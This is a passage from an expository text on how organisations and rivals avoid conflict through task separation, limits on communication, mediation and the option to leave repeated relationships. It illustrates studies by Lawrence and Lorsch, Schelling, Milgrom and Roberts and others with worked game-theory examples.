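Parnas treated a module as an assignment of responsibility, so the table also shows how many groups of programmers might have to agree on each change. Under the conventional plan, the groups would have to design complicated data formats together before starting work. They could start much sooner under the alternative, because they could agree on a short list of commands instead.

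These counts come from analysing two designs for a small program, not from observing teams, so they show fewer occasions for disagreement but not necessarily fewer fights. Hiding details can also slow down a program that constantly switches between modules, unless programmers have special tools to prevent this.

### What studies of firms have found

Lawrence and Lorsch (1967), in *Organization and environment*, studied ten American firms, six in plastics, two in food and two in containers. They used interviews and questionnaires to measure what they called differentiation, or how much each firm's departments differed in their goals, time horizons and ways of working. They also measured integration, or how well the departments worked together where they had to, and compared both measures with the firm's performance.

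The plastics firms faced an uncertain market. According to *Lessons from Paul R. Lawrence and Jay W. Lorsch*, an online summary of their work, the successful ones had both high differentiation and high integration. The container business was more stable, and its successful firms were less differentiated. According to the summary, the more successful organisations also had people whose job was to connect the departments, and whose influence came more from competence and knowledge than from rank.

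Separation alone could not have produced this result, because a plastics firm can't launch a new material unless its researchers, factory managers and sales staff make some decisions together. The successful firms let these departments become very different but also put effort into the decisions they still had to share. However, the study covered only ten firms, and only two of them made containers. Success may also have improved cooperation between departments, rather than resulting from it.

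Many more studies have examined whether companies draw their internal boundaries where technical links are weakest. Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies that compared technical links with organisational ties, such as regular communication, a shared workplace or a common employer. Of the 50 studies that described existing patterns in firms and industries, 70 per cent found a strong match, 22 per cent a partial match and 8 per cent none.

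An organisation's structure can also shape its technology, so the match between the two doesn't show that managers design their organisations around the technology. In 1968 the programmer Melvin Conway argued that organisations tend to produce designs that copy their own patterns of communication. Two teams that never talk are unlikely to build parts that depend closely on each other, because such parts rarely work together by chance.

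Of 18 descriptive studies of open collaborative projects, most of which produce software, 10 found no match between the way people were organised and the way the parts of the product depended on each other. In some projects, people formed brief groups to work on closely linked tasks, and in others the main developers contributed to many modules. Colfer and Baldwin attribute this to digital tools that give people new ways to coordinate. If they are right, separation is partly a substitute for good coordination, and people need less separation as coordination becomes easier.

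The review also covered 64 studies of firm performance. Firms with matching boundaries did well in 21 of them and badly in 6, while firms without a match did well in 13 and badly in 10. These results favour matching boundaries, but many firms succeeded without them, often by building long-term cooperative relationships with suppliers or partners. The studies measured communication and performance more than conflict, so they support separation mainly as a way to organise complicated work, and it remains uncertain how much conflict it prevents.

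### When separation costs too much

Separation is worthwhile when the conflict it prevents would do more harm than the duplicated work, lost cooperation and narrow decisions it causes, and when no cheaper remedy would work better. Suppose two departments share a laboratory that costs 100 a year. Separate laboratories would cost 70 each, because both would need some of the same equipment, so separation adds 40 a year. If quarrels over the shared laboratory cost 30 a year, the company should put up with them rather than separate the departments. If they cost 60, separation saves 20. A booking system that costs 15 and reduces the cost of quarrels from 60 to 20 would be better still, because it saves 25.

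Separation can end a quarrel without ending the loss that caused it, and that loss is harder to notice than duplication, which shows up in the accounts. Suppose a production department saves 10 a year by making goods in long runs, which costs the marketing department 25 in lost sales. The two departments argue about the schedule as long as they have to agree on it. If production gains sole control of the schedule and answers only for its own costs, the argument stops but the company loses 15 a year.

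Both departments would be better off if marketing paid production something between 10 and 25 for shorter runs. Companies sometimes set internal prices for this purpose, and Pondy listed them among the few well-developed ways to resolve disputes between departments. But having to negotiate a price gives production a reason to exaggerate its costs and marketing a reason to understate its losses. The company has recovered some of the lost value by making the departments depend on each other again.

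Separation is especially risky when nobody yet knows which tasks depend on each other. In the 10 studies where firms did badly because their boundaries did not match the dependencies between tasks, Colfer and Baldwin found that the firms had divided the work too early and then had to deal with unexpected links. In the 1990s and early 2000s, Ford moved quickly to hand the design and testing of whole sections of its cars to suppliers and failed, while Hyundai moved more slowly and seemed to be succeeding.

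Even boundaries that suit today's product can prevent people from seeing a better one. Henderson and Clark (1990) found that established makers of the machines that print circuits onto computer chips had organised themselves around their existing designs and struggled to see the advantages of new designs that changed how the components fitted together. In the bicycle industry, specialist firms made separate parts of the drive train until the Japanese company Shimano introduced a better drive train that combined them. Demand for the separate parts collapsed, and specialist firms left the business.

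A company can avoid some of these losses by dividing the tasks without dividing the knowledge as strictly. It might buy a component from a supplier but keep engineers who understand how that component works and what else it affects. Twenty of the studies that Colfer and Baldwin reviewed examined firms with partly matching boundaries like these, and all the firms did well. These firms are probably not representative, because researchers looking for good practice tend to study successful ones.

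## Limiting communication: when silence helps and when it harms

Dividing tasks between people also reduces how much they talk, because they have less to decide together. Other restraints limit communication directly. A manager may refuse to hear appeals about next year's budget, and a judge may forbid a man to contact his former wife. These limits can prevent conflict because many fights start with a message, such as a threat, a plea for special treatment or a public insult. But they can also block an offer that would have settled the dispute. Private information is one of the causes of war, and talking can reveal it, so agents often have good reason to keep talking.

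### Threats that never arrive

Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a threat works only if the other side receives it. Someone who makes a threat commits to doing something costly, hoping never to do it. If the victim never learns what the threatener wants, the threat can't change what the victim does.

Suppose A threatens to smash the windows of a shopkeeper, B, unless B pays 20. Smashing them would do B damage worth 50, and A would lose the equivalent of 10 in effort and risk.

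1. If B hears the threat and believes it, B pays, because 20 is less than 50. A gains 20 and never touches the windows.
2. If B doesn't hear the threat, B doesn't pay. A can then smash the windows and lose 10, or do nothing and look like a bluffer.
3. If A knows beforehand that B won't hear the threat, A has no reason to make it.

B is safe only in the third case, which depends on what A believes. Suppose A has to commit before finding out whether the message arrived, perhaps by hiring someone to smash the windows unless the money appears. If the message gets through with probability *r*, A expects to gain 20*r* − 10(1 − *r*), which is positive whenever *r* is above one third. At *r* = 0.4, A still makes the threat, and three times in five B loses the windows without a chance to pay. B expects to lose 38, compared with 20 if every message arrived, so blocking most threats can be worse for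 B than blocking none.

So anyone who wants this protection has to let others see that they can't be reached. Schelling noticed that being unreachable can be an advantage even when nobody is making threats. In his example, two people have parachuted into different places and need to meet, but neither wants to walk. If one has a radio that can only send, that person can announce their location and wait there, because the other has no way to argue.

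Silence blocks promises as well as threats. Suppose B runs a noisy machine at night, which earns B 10 and costs A 30 in lost sleep. A could pay B 20 to turn it off, and both would be 10 better off. But if B has stopped answering the door to avoid threats, B will never hear the offer. B is right to keep the door shut if there is one threat costing 20 for every offer worth 10, but should open it if there are three such offers for every threat.

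Some threats also keep the peace. A country that would fight to defend a river can prevent an invasion by saying so, but only if the would-be invader hears it. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long message in which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed a way to end the standoff. The two governments set up a direct line the following year.

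### Closing the door to lobbyists

In *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations* (1988), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied employees who spend working time trying to sway their superiors on decisions that affect them. In their theory, even competent, honest superiors listen, because employees know useful things. This gives employees a reason to spend too much time making their case.

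Suppose a chief executive can fund a project in only one of two departments. Without hearing from the managers, the chief executive picks the better project 50 per cent of the time. Reports from both managers would raise that to 80 per cent. The better project is worth 50 more than the other, so the reports are worth 0.3 × 50 = 15. But each manager would spend time worth 10 to the company on writing a report and finding fault with the other's. The reports would therefore cost the company 20, so it does better to decide without them.

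A chief executive will find it hard to keep refusing managers' reports. Once the reports are written, reading them would improve the decision without taking any more of the managers' time. Managers who expect the chief executive to give in will write them anyway. The company therefore needs a rule that the chief executive can't easily break, such as a fixed formula for dividing the budget. Many airlines let cabin crew choose their routes in order of seniority, which leaves little to lobby about. This does the airline little harm, because the crew care much more than the airline does about who flies where.

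A company can also reduce what employees stand to gain from lobbying. If managers lobby in proportion to their own stake, halving the bonus for winning the investment would cut the cost of lobbying from 20 to 10. It would then be worthwhile for the chief executive to read the reports. Milgrom and Roberts similarly argued that employees have less reason to fight over jobs that pay about the same. But smaller rewards may also weaken the incentive to do good work.

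Lobbying is likely to be worst in a declining unit, because its staff may lose their jobs and the rest of the company has money that could save them. Margaret Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts argued in *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes* (1992) that this can be a reason to sell the unit. Suppose a company owns a growing software business and a declining printing business. The printing managers spend time worth 8 a year asking for a subsidy, and the software managers spend time worth 7 resisting it. Sharing offices and accountants saves the company 10 a year. Selling the printing business would lose that saving of 10 but end lobbying that costs 15.

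The sale works by removing the superior who could move money from one business to the other. If the buyer were a conglomerate with profitable units of its own, the lobbying would continue under the new owner. Even an independent company can find someone new to lobby, as American carmakers did when they asked Congress for a rescue in 2008.

The theory predicts that companies will sell declining units more often than growing ones. Companies do often sell units that are doing badly, but they may need the cash, or a specialist may be able to run the unit better. Sales alone are therefore weak evidence that lobbying was the reason.

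Limiting communication can also keep bad news from decision-makers. If the chief executive refuses to discuss budgets, a factory manager may find it harder to explain that a boiler is about to fail. The case for silence is strongest when employees have little to say that would improve the decision, and weakest when only they know about a danger.

### Third parties who provoke a fight

Sometimes the harmful message comes from someone outside the dispute. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), Baliga and Sjöström modelled an extremist whose only possible action is to speak in public, which can still make two leaders more likely to fight.

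Each leader chooses to be hawkish or dovish. Being hawkish has a cost, *c*, which differs between leaders and which the rival can't observe. Suppose *c* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and a leader's payoffs are as follows:

| | Rival is dovish | Rival is hawkish |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader is hawkish** | 2 − *c* | −*c* |
| **Leader is dovish** | 0 | −6 |

A leader whose cost *c* is below 2 is always hawkish, and one whose cost is above 6 is always dovish. Leaders in between are hawkish only if they are frightened enough that the rival will be. If the rival will be hawkish with probability *p*, a leader does better by being hawkish when *c* is below 2 + 4*p*. With no extremist, the equilibrium cutoff is a cost of about 3.3, so each leader is hawkish a third of the time and both are dovish 44 per cent of the time.

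Now suppose there is an extremist in A's country who knows A's cost and wants A to be hawkish but B to stay dovish. Provoking B is worthwhile only if it will change what A does, which in this example happens when A's cost is between about 3.4 and 4.4. B understands this, so it takes a provocation as a sign that A is about to turn hawkish, and responds hawkishly unless its own cost is above 6. A expects this response and turns hawkish out of fear.

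The extremist does damage even by staying silent. Silence tells B that A is not one of the wavering leaders, all of whom would have been dovish if left alone. B then raises the estimated chance that A is hawkish from 33 to 38 per cent, and becomes a little more hawkish too. Although the extremist provokes B only a tenth of the time, the extremist's presence lowers the chance that both leaders are dovish from 44 to 36 per cent and raises the chance that both are hawkish from 11 to 18 per cent.

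Baliga and Sjöström proved that in games like this one both leaders, whatever their costs, would be better off without the extremist's messages. This holds even for a leader of A's country who is as keen on aggression as the extremist, because the messages make B more hawkish too. The two leaders would still struggle to agree to ignore provocations. Each wants the other to stay calm regardless of their own plans, so an appeal for calm isn't evidence that the leader making it will stay calm. A leader who ignores a provocation may also look weak at home and lose office.

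One of their real examples is the attack on India's parliament in December 2001 by militants whom Pakistan's intelligence agency had sponsored. India mobilised for war, and Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. The example illustrates the theory but doesn't test it, because nobody knows what the two governments would have done without the attack.

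The model also suggests that a ban on provocations should be public, because B will still draw conclusions from silence if B thinks the extremist could have spoken. A ban should also leave the leaders free to talk to each other. In 2004, Baliga and Sjöström found that direct messages between two leaders could make peace more likely in the same kind of game. This worked because the leaders most at risk of turning hawkish out of fear could identify themselves, which reassured the rest.

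These results depend on one side's aggression making the other more aggressive. In a contest like hawk-dove, where one side's toughness makes the other back down, only a pacifist has influence, not a provocateur. A peace rally in A's country makes B bolder, which leads A to give way.

Some evidence from the Rwandan genocide suggests that blocking broadcasts can reduce violence. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), David Yanagizawa-Drott compared Rwandan villages that could receive the radio station RTLM, which urged Hutus to kill Tutsis in 1994, with villages where hills blocked the signal. He attributed about a tenth of the participation in the genocide to the broadcasts. However, RTLM's announcers were mainly rallying their own side rather than trying to provoke the other.

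### Talk within groups and between them

Communication within a group can worsen conflict by helping members organise against outsiders. In *Communication and efficiency in competitive coordination games* (Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang, 2012), pairs of groups competed in a weakest-link contest, in which a group's strength depends on the member who contributes least. Groups whose members could talk among themselves competed more fiercely and earned less than groups that could not communicate. Allowing rival groups to talk to each other made competition less destructive and raised earnings.

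Suppose, for example, that each member of the winning group receives 60, and a group's chance of winning is its share of the two groups' combined strength. Anyone who spends more than their group's lowest spender wastes the difference, so nobody wants to raise their spending alone. A group that can't talk may therefore stay at any common amount up to 15. If everyone in both groups spends 5, each group wins half the time and each person expects 30 − 5 = 25.

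Now suppose one group can talk. Its members can agree to raise their spending together, and against a rival that still spends 5 their best choice is about 12 each. They then win 71 per cent of the time. If both groups can talk, each keeps responding to the other until everyone spends 15, and the chance of winning is back to one half. Each person's expected payoff is shown here:

| | Other group can't talk | Other group can talk |
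|---|---|---|
| **Your group can't talk** | 25 | 12 |
| **Your group can talk** | 30 | 15 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between groups, in which talking internally amounts to defecting. Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2017), in *Asymmetric and Endogenous Communication in Competition Between Groups*, let groups vote on whether to open their internal channels. The groups voted to open them, although they would have earned more if both had kept them closed. When only one group could talk, it spent more than its silent rival but earned no more than groups did when neither could talk, so the experiment did not reproduce the advantage in the example.

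Leibbrandt and Sääksvuori (2012), in *Communication in intergroup conflicts*, found a similar pattern in repeated contests between the same groups over a fixed number of rounds. Groups spent more on conflict when people could talk only to their own side than when nobody could talk. When people could also talk to the other side, groups spent less than when nobody could talk, and many of these groups avoided the contest by taking turns to win. In the worked example, taking turns with almost no spending would give each person nearly 30 a round on average, twice what they get when both groups talk only among themselves.

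Talk within a group was therefore harmful mainly when it excluded the other side. Appointing a leader for each group did not reduce overspending overall in *Let's (not) escalate this! Leadership and communication in a group contest* (2026), an experiment by Florian Heine and Arno Riedl.

### When talking helps people cooperate

A much larger body of experiments has found that talking helps people cooperate. Most use social dilemmas, such as the prisoner's dilemma and similar games for larger groups, in which everyone gains if all contribute but each person gains by holding back. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 results and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation (*d* = 1.01). If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average participant who could talk cooperated more than about 84 per cent of those who could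 not.

The effect was larger for face-to-face discussion (1.21) than for written messages (0.46), and larger in bigger groups. Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and cooperation*, compared nine features of social dilemmas across six decades of research and found that communication and sanctions (rewards and punishments) increased cooperation most.

People often feel bound by promises, and many will cooperate if they expect their partner to, although in the simplest version of game theory a promise to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma is worthless. He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, found that face-to-face communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. They attributed about 74 per cent of the increase to people's ability to judge whether their partner was the cooperative type. That would help explain why written messages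 raise cooperation less, since it is harder to judge a stranger from a note than from a conversation.

These findings are compatible with the contest experiments. In most social dilemma experiments, everyone who gains or loses can join the conversation. Talking also helps people cooperate in contests between groups, but when they talk only to their own side, they cooperate at the other side's expense. Similarly, competition law forbids rival firms to agree on prices because their cooperation would cost their customers money.

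### When both sides can make threats

Talking helps much less if each side can also hurt the other. Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss showed this with a game they first described in *The Effect of Threat upon Interpersonal Bargaining* (1960). Two players each ran an imaginary trucking company and earned 60 cents for every delivery, minus a cent for every second it took. Their shortest routes shared a stretch of one-lane road, which they entered from opposite ends. A longer road avoided the other truck but guaranteed a loss of at least 10 cents. Both players could make money by taking turns on the short road.

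In some pairs, one or both players also had a gate that could shut the other's truck out of the one-lane road. The players could not talk, and each pair made 20 trips. Their average earnings were:

| | First player | Second player | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody had a gate** | $1.22 | $0.81 | $2.03 |
| **Only the first player had a gate** | −$1.19 | −$2.87 | −$4.06 |
| **Both players had a gate** | −$4.07 | −$4.69 | −$8.75 |

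The second player lost $2.87 when only the first had a gate, and $4.69 when both did. Having a gate therefore left a player worse off, even when the opponent already had one.

Deutsch and Krauss then gave players an intercom, and reported the results in *Studies of Interpersonal Bargaining* (1962). When talking was optional, most players said little and outcomes hardly changed. When players had to talk on every trip, pairs with one gate did considerably better, but pairs with two gates still did badly. In a 1966 follow-up, Krauss and Deutsch found that talking helped more when they coached players to propose arrangements fair to both. To benefit from the intercom, players therefore had to use it to make acceptable offers.

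These results should be treated with caution. The money was imaginary, so players could care more about beating each other than about earnings without losing anything real. Philip Gallo found in 1966 that pairs who played for real money cooperated much more, even when they had gates. A gate also does actual damage, so the game doesn't separate the effect of threatening someone from the effect of blocking the road. In another 1966 study, Robert Shomer, Alice Davis and Harold Kelley gave players a separate way to signal a threat and found that threats alone did little harm. The experiments are better evidence against giving both sides a weapon that is easy to use than against letting them make threats.

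### Talking through a mediator

Two sides that can't safely tell each other the truth may still be able to tell a mediator, a third party who controls what information passes between them but cannot force an outcome. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) works out when mediation is better than direct talks. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tests that model with numbers that make it easy to follow.

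Two sides dispute a prize worth 100. Each is equally likely to be strong or weak, and knows only its own strength. War reduces the prize to 70. Evenly matched sides would get 35 each from a war, while a strong side would take all 70 from a weak one. A strong side therefore expects 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 35 = 52.5 from fighting, so it rejects an equal split of 50 each. Better information could prevent some of these wars, but a weak side has a reason to claim to be strong.

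To discourage weak sides from claiming to be strong, negotiations must sometimes fail when both sides claim strength. They must fail more often when the lie is more tempting.

In direct talks, a weak side has a strong incentive to claim that it is strong. A strong side that hears its opponent admit weakness knows that it could win 70 by fighting, so it won't accept less. An honest weak side therefore gets 50 from a weak opponent and 30 from a strong one, or 40 on average. A weak side that lies gets 70 from a weak opponent. If two sides that claim to be strong split the prize equally with probability *s* and fight otherwise, the liar gets an average of 50*s* from a strong opponent and 35 + 25*s* overall. Honesty is worthwhile only if *s* is no more than one fifth. Two strong sides must then fight at least four times in five, so war breaks out in at least 20 per cent of all disputes.

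The mediator can do better by listening to each side in private and sometimes hiding that a side is weak. When the sides differ in strength, the mediator recommends 70 for the strong side five times in eight and an equal split otherwise. When both are strong, the mediator recommends an equal split half the time and otherwise walks away, which leads to war.

A strong side that receives an offer of 50 can't tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. Out of every seven such offers, three involve a weak opponent and four involve a strong one. Fighting is therefore worth 3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 35 = 50 on average, so the strong side gains nothing by refusing.

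This also means that a weak side loses less by being honest, since it now averages 37.5 against a strong opponent instead of 30. If it lies, it averages 62.5 against a weak opponent instead of 70. Overall, it averages 43.75 whether it lies or not, so it has no reason to lie, even though two strong sides now fight only half the time.

An arbitrator can enforce a decision once both sides have agreed to take part, so it could award a strong side 62.5 against a weak one. A mediator could not recommend that split, because it would reveal the opponent's weakness and the strong side would fight for 70. But the mediator can sometimes recommend 70 and sometimes 50, which gives the strong side the same average and prevents as many wars as arbitration.

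| | Direct talks | Mediator | Arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both weak** | 50–50 | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| **One strong, one weak** | 70–30 | 70–30 five times in eight, otherwise 50–50 | 62.5–37.5 |
| **Both strong** | 50–50 one time in five, otherwise war | 50–50 half the time, otherwise war | 50–50 half the time, otherwise war |
| **Chance of peace** | 80% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

Hörner and colleagues proved that the best mediator does as well as the best arbitrator throughout their model, but a mediator does better than direct talks only under some conditions. If a third of sides are strong instead of half, mediation and direct talks both keep the peace 78 per cent of the time. Peace is less likely than when half are strong because a weak side that bluffs is more likely to meet another weak side. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay (2010) found no advantage for mediators when each side's secret is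 how much war would cost it rather than how likely it is to win.

The mediator also has to be willing to walk away and let a war happen. If the mediator always kept looking for a settlement, weak sides would have no reason to be honest, and Hörner and colleagues found that such a mediator does no better than direct talks. Walking away is hard for someone whose job is to make peace, but a professional mediator with a reputation to protect may manage it.

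### What happened in the laboratory

To test the model, Casella and colleagues had 144 people, most of them students, play the game for money. A computer acted as the mediator, and the players could see exactly how it would respond to each pair of messages. In the sessions where half the players were strong, weak players admitted their weakness 57 per cent of the time to the computer and 31 per cent of the time to an opponent. But players reached peace no more often with the mediator (55 per cent of the time) than without it (57 per cent). The model's prediction with the mediator was 87.5 per cent.

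One reason was that many weak players still lied, so both players claimed to be strong more often and the computer withdrew more often. The other was that strong players who had told the truth refused more than a third of the equal splits they were offered. Even a little lying makes refusal sensible. If one weak player in ten claims to be strong, an offer of 50 is slightly more likely to involve a weak opponent, and fighting becomes worth about 50.3. Each refusal therefore starts a war for almost no gain to the strong player.

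The experiment supports the claim that privacy makes people more honest. It also suggests that the mediator's exact formula is too fragile to rely on, because it leaves a strong side with no margin for doubt. Mediators in real disputes can question each side, check its claims and adjust their proposals, which the computer could not do. But when other players, who were inexperienced, replaced the computer as mediator, the rate of peace fell to 50 per cent.

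### Choosing what to block

Whether limiting communication prevents conflict depends largely on who can still talk to whom. A limit that stops an extremist from provoking two leaders would make things worse if it also stopped the leaders from talking to each other. A rule against talking within a group may reduce its fights with other groups, but would make its members less able to cooperate.

What people talk about also matters. *Identity, Communication, and Conflict* (Chowdhury, Dimova and Fromell, 2023) reports an experiment in which British and immigrant players in the United Kingdom competed in pairs, and some could tell their rival a personal characteristic of their choice. This did not significantly change the average level of conflict. A friendly fact about oneself is neither an offer nor a reason to expect cooperation, which makes the result less surprising.

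Courts can apply these distinctions to separated parents who quarrel over their children. If the parents stopped communicating, they would trade fewer insults, but one of them might not find out that a child had a fever. Some courts therefore order parents to write only about the children, using a messaging service that keeps a permanent record. Others let them communicate only through lawyers. The parents can still exchange practical information and offers, while anyone who sends a threat leaves evidence of it. But rules about messages don't remove a parent's power to keep the children away from the other parent, which works much like the gate in the trucking game.

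## The option to leave in repeated dealings

Players in the trucking game could always avoid the gate by taking the longer road, but that road guaranteed a loss. Many people have a better alternative, which is to stop dealing with a troublesome partner and find another. A shopkeeper can change suppliers, and a tenant can move out. This ability to end an interaction without the other side's consent is called an exit option.

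When people deal with each other repeatedly, the option to leave both discourages cheating and makes it easier to get away with. A victim can punish a cheat by ending a profitable relationship, but a cheat can also leave before the victim retaliates and then cheat someone new. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how easily a cheat can replace a lost partner.

### Hit and run

In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose the game has many rounds, and players value a payoff in the next round at *d* times the same payoff now. *d* is below 1 because players are impatient, or because they may die before the next round.

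Two players who cannot leave each other can each cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. A player who cheats gains 2 at once, by getting 5 instead of 3, but loses 2 in every later round, by getting 1 instead of 3. If each round matters *d* times as much as the one before, the later losses add up to 2(*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …), or 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which is at least 2 when *d* is at least 0.5. These players can therefore keep cooperating if the next round matters at least half as much as this one.

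Now suppose that anyone can leave after any round and immediately find a new partner who knows nothing about their past. The threat to defect for ever no longer deters cheating, because a cheat can leave before it is carried out. If everyone cooperates with new partners, a cheat can defect, leave and defect against the next person, collecting 5 in every round. This beats the 3 from steady cooperation however patient the cheat is. Others would do better by copying the cheat, and cooperation would collapse.

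### Paying to start again

Cooperation can survive hit-and-run if new partners always defect for the first *n* rounds, cooperate from then on, and leave anyone who departs from this pattern. Someone who cheats after the opening rounds still gains 2, but then spends *n* rounds getting 1 a round with the next partner, when the old partner would have given 3. The loss is worth 2(*d* + *d*² + … + *d*ⁿ), so cheating brings no net gain if the sum in brackets is at least 1.

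One opening round never suffices, because *d* is below 1. Two suffice if *d* + *d*² is at least 1, which means that *d* must be at least 0.618. Longer openings deter less patient cheats, but everyone has to wait longer to cooperate:

| Opening rounds of defection | Smallest *d* that deters cheating | Average payoff per round if *d* is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Cooperation fails |
| 2 | 0.618 | 2.28 |
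| 3 | 0.544 | 2.02 |
| 5 | 0.509 | 1.66 |

The averages weight each round by how much the players value it. Locked-in partners with the same patience would average 3, so free and anonymous exit lowers these players' average by at least 0.72 a round, even though nobody cheats. *d* must also stay above 0.5, the threshold for locked-in partners, however long the opening lasts.

Takako Fujiwara-Greve and Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara (2009) analysed such arrangements in a model of a very large population whose members can leave at will and don't know each other's histories. The opening rounds, in which partners defect, are known as a trust-building phase. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues point out in *Repeated games with partner choice* (2025) that partners build trust in this phase by both staying, not by defecting.

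The phase can be shorter when cooperation is worth more. In the working-paper version, Graser and colleagues (2024) suppose that cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by *b*. A phase of *T* rounds then deters cheating if *b* is at least (1 − *d*^(*T*+1))/(*d* − *d*^(*T*+1)). With *b* = 2, the gain from cheating equals the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, as in the example above, and two rounds again require *d* to be at least 0.618. With *b* = 3, cheating still gains 1, but a player who restarts loses 2 in each round of the phase, so one round is enough if *d* is at least 0.5.

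A trust-building phase is fragile, because two newcomers who both intend to cooperate would do better to skip it. If everyone skipped it, cheating a partner and then leaving would become worthwhile again. To prevent this, players in the 2009 model leave a partner who cooperates too early, which few people seem likely to do. Starting with low stakes is a more believable approach. A manufacturer might give a new supplier small orders for the first few months, which limits what the supplier can gain by cheating and gives both firms something to lose by starting again elsewhere.

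New partners could also exchange gifts, an idea that Lorne Carmichael and Bentley MacLeod developed in 1997. If *d* is 0.8 and each new partner must give something that costs 2.5, a cheat gains 2 now and loses 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 when buying the next gift, so cooperation can begin in the first round. The gift has to be worth little to the person who receives it, or cheats could recover the cost by collecting a gift from each new partner.

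### How leaving sorts people

The calculations so far assume that everyone is a potential cheat who responds to incentives. Leaving can also help cooperators in a population where some people always defect, because it changes who plays with whom.

Suppose half the population always defects, and the other half always cooperates but leaves any partner who defects. Defectors leave each other too. In the first round, random matching pairs half the cooperators with each other. These pairs stay together while everyone else looks for a new partner, so cooperators make up only a third of the searchers. In the next round more cooperators find each other, and their share of the searchers falls to a quarter.

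| Round | Share of cooperators among people seeking partners | Average payoff of all cooperators | Average payoff of defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 2.40 | 1.80 |

Cooperators earn more than defectors in the third round and have more in total after six rounds. Defectors have few people left to exploit, because most cooperators are no longer looking for partners. Cooperators don't have to identify defectors in advance or retaliate against them.

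This example leaves out births and deaths, which would keep sending cooperators back to look for partners. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo (2014), in *Leave and let leave*, simulated a population of 400 in which players died at random and newcomers arrived. Each player either always cooperated or always defected, and had a fixed rule for when to leave. One newcomer in twenty took up a rule at random, and the rest tended to copy whoever was earning most. The payoffs were the same as above, except that a lone defector got 4 instead of 5.

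Cooperation depended heavily on how long players lived. When they lived for 5 rounds on average, cooperation almost disappeared. When they lived for 50, it became common whatever rules the population started with. At 20 rounds, the population could settle into either pattern and sometimes switched between them. In the cooperative pattern, both players cooperated in 68 per cent of pairs.

The most successful cooperators stayed with other cooperators and left defectors. In a run that started with cooperators who never left anyone, defectors multiplied by exploiting them. As these victims died out, the defectors had less to live on, and cooperators who left defectors took over.

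Defectors never disappeared, because they do well when most people looking for partners are cooperators. If a share *s* of the people looking cooperate, a defector who gets a new partner every round averages 4*s* + (1 − *s*) a round. Steady cooperation is worth about 3 a round to very long-lived players, and defectors do equally well when *s* is two thirds. Nearly all pairs could then be cooperating even though a third of the people looking for partners are defectors. The risk of meeting a defector discourages people from leaving a good partner, much as a trust-building phase does.

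The model favors exit because its players could not respond to defection in any other way. Without the option to leave, cooperation could not have lasted. In an earlier model, published by the same three researchers in 2010, players could also change how they treated a partner they stayed with. Cooperation still depended mainly on cooperators who simply left defectors. Players using tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, survived only in small numbers.

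### Leaving or retaliating

Graser and colleagues made a more demanding comparison by giving simulated players the full range of retaliatory strategies, both with and without the option to leave their partners. In a population of 100 players, successful strategies spread, and random mutation could make strategies more complicated. The researchers varied the benefit of cooperation from 1 to 6 times its cost, and the chance that a pair would stay together if neither partner chose to leave from 1 to 95 per cent.

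Averaged over all these settings, there was 42 per cent more cooperation with exit than without it, and exit did not reduce cooperation in any setting. The highest average for any setting was 78.5 per cent cooperation, with exit. The average increase would have been somewhat smaller if the researchers had included benefits of up to 7 times the cost. But the direction of the effect is clear, which is surprising because universal cooperation from the first round cannot be stable when exit is possible.

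Leaving is often a better punishment than retaliating. Two kinds of player defect in the first round of a partnership and then cooperate. If their partner defects after that, one kind leaves and the other stays and defects forever. When defectors are rare, the players who stay do more to hold them back, because a defector whose partner always retaliates can't exploit anyone else. When defectors are more common, the players who leave benefit because defectors increasingly meet each other.

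The player who leaves also has a good chance of finding someone better. If cooperation gives the partner three times what the cooperator gives up, and pairs have an 80 per cent chance of surviving each round, leaving is better than staying to retaliate unless defectors make up more than about 91 per cent of the players looking for partners. Graser and colleagues proved that, in any mix of players who leave, players who retaliate and players who always defect, those who leave do better than those who retaliate if cooperation goes on to prevail.

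Exit also makes it easier for cooperation to start. In a population where everyone defects, players who leave after every round do no worse than the rest and may become common by chance. A new kind of player can then appear that defects once, stays, and cooperates if its partner also stayed. Because only these new players stay, they recognise each other without exchanging messages and start to earn more than everyone else.

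Cooperation eventually broke down in both sets of simulations. When nobody defects, players who don't punish defectors do as well as those who do, so they can spread until defectors arrive and exploit them. The option to leave made cooperation more common on average, partly because the population recovered faster from these breakdowns.

The simulated players also never made mistakes. If each partner in a cooperating pair defected by accident one round in twenty, and both left after any defection, the pair would last about ten rounds on average. People who forgive an occasional defection keep good partners for longer, but give cheats more chances to exploit them.

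### When people can refuse to play

Esther Hauk tested the option to leave in an experiment with students in Barcelona (*Multiple prisoner's dilemma games with(out) an outside option*, 1999). Groups of seven played ten games of ten rounds each, and every student played against the other six at the same time. In each pair, both players gained 5 if they both cooperated and lost 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector gained 7 and the other player lost 6. Some groups had to play every round. In the other groups, a pair played only if both students agreed to, and otherwise each got 0.

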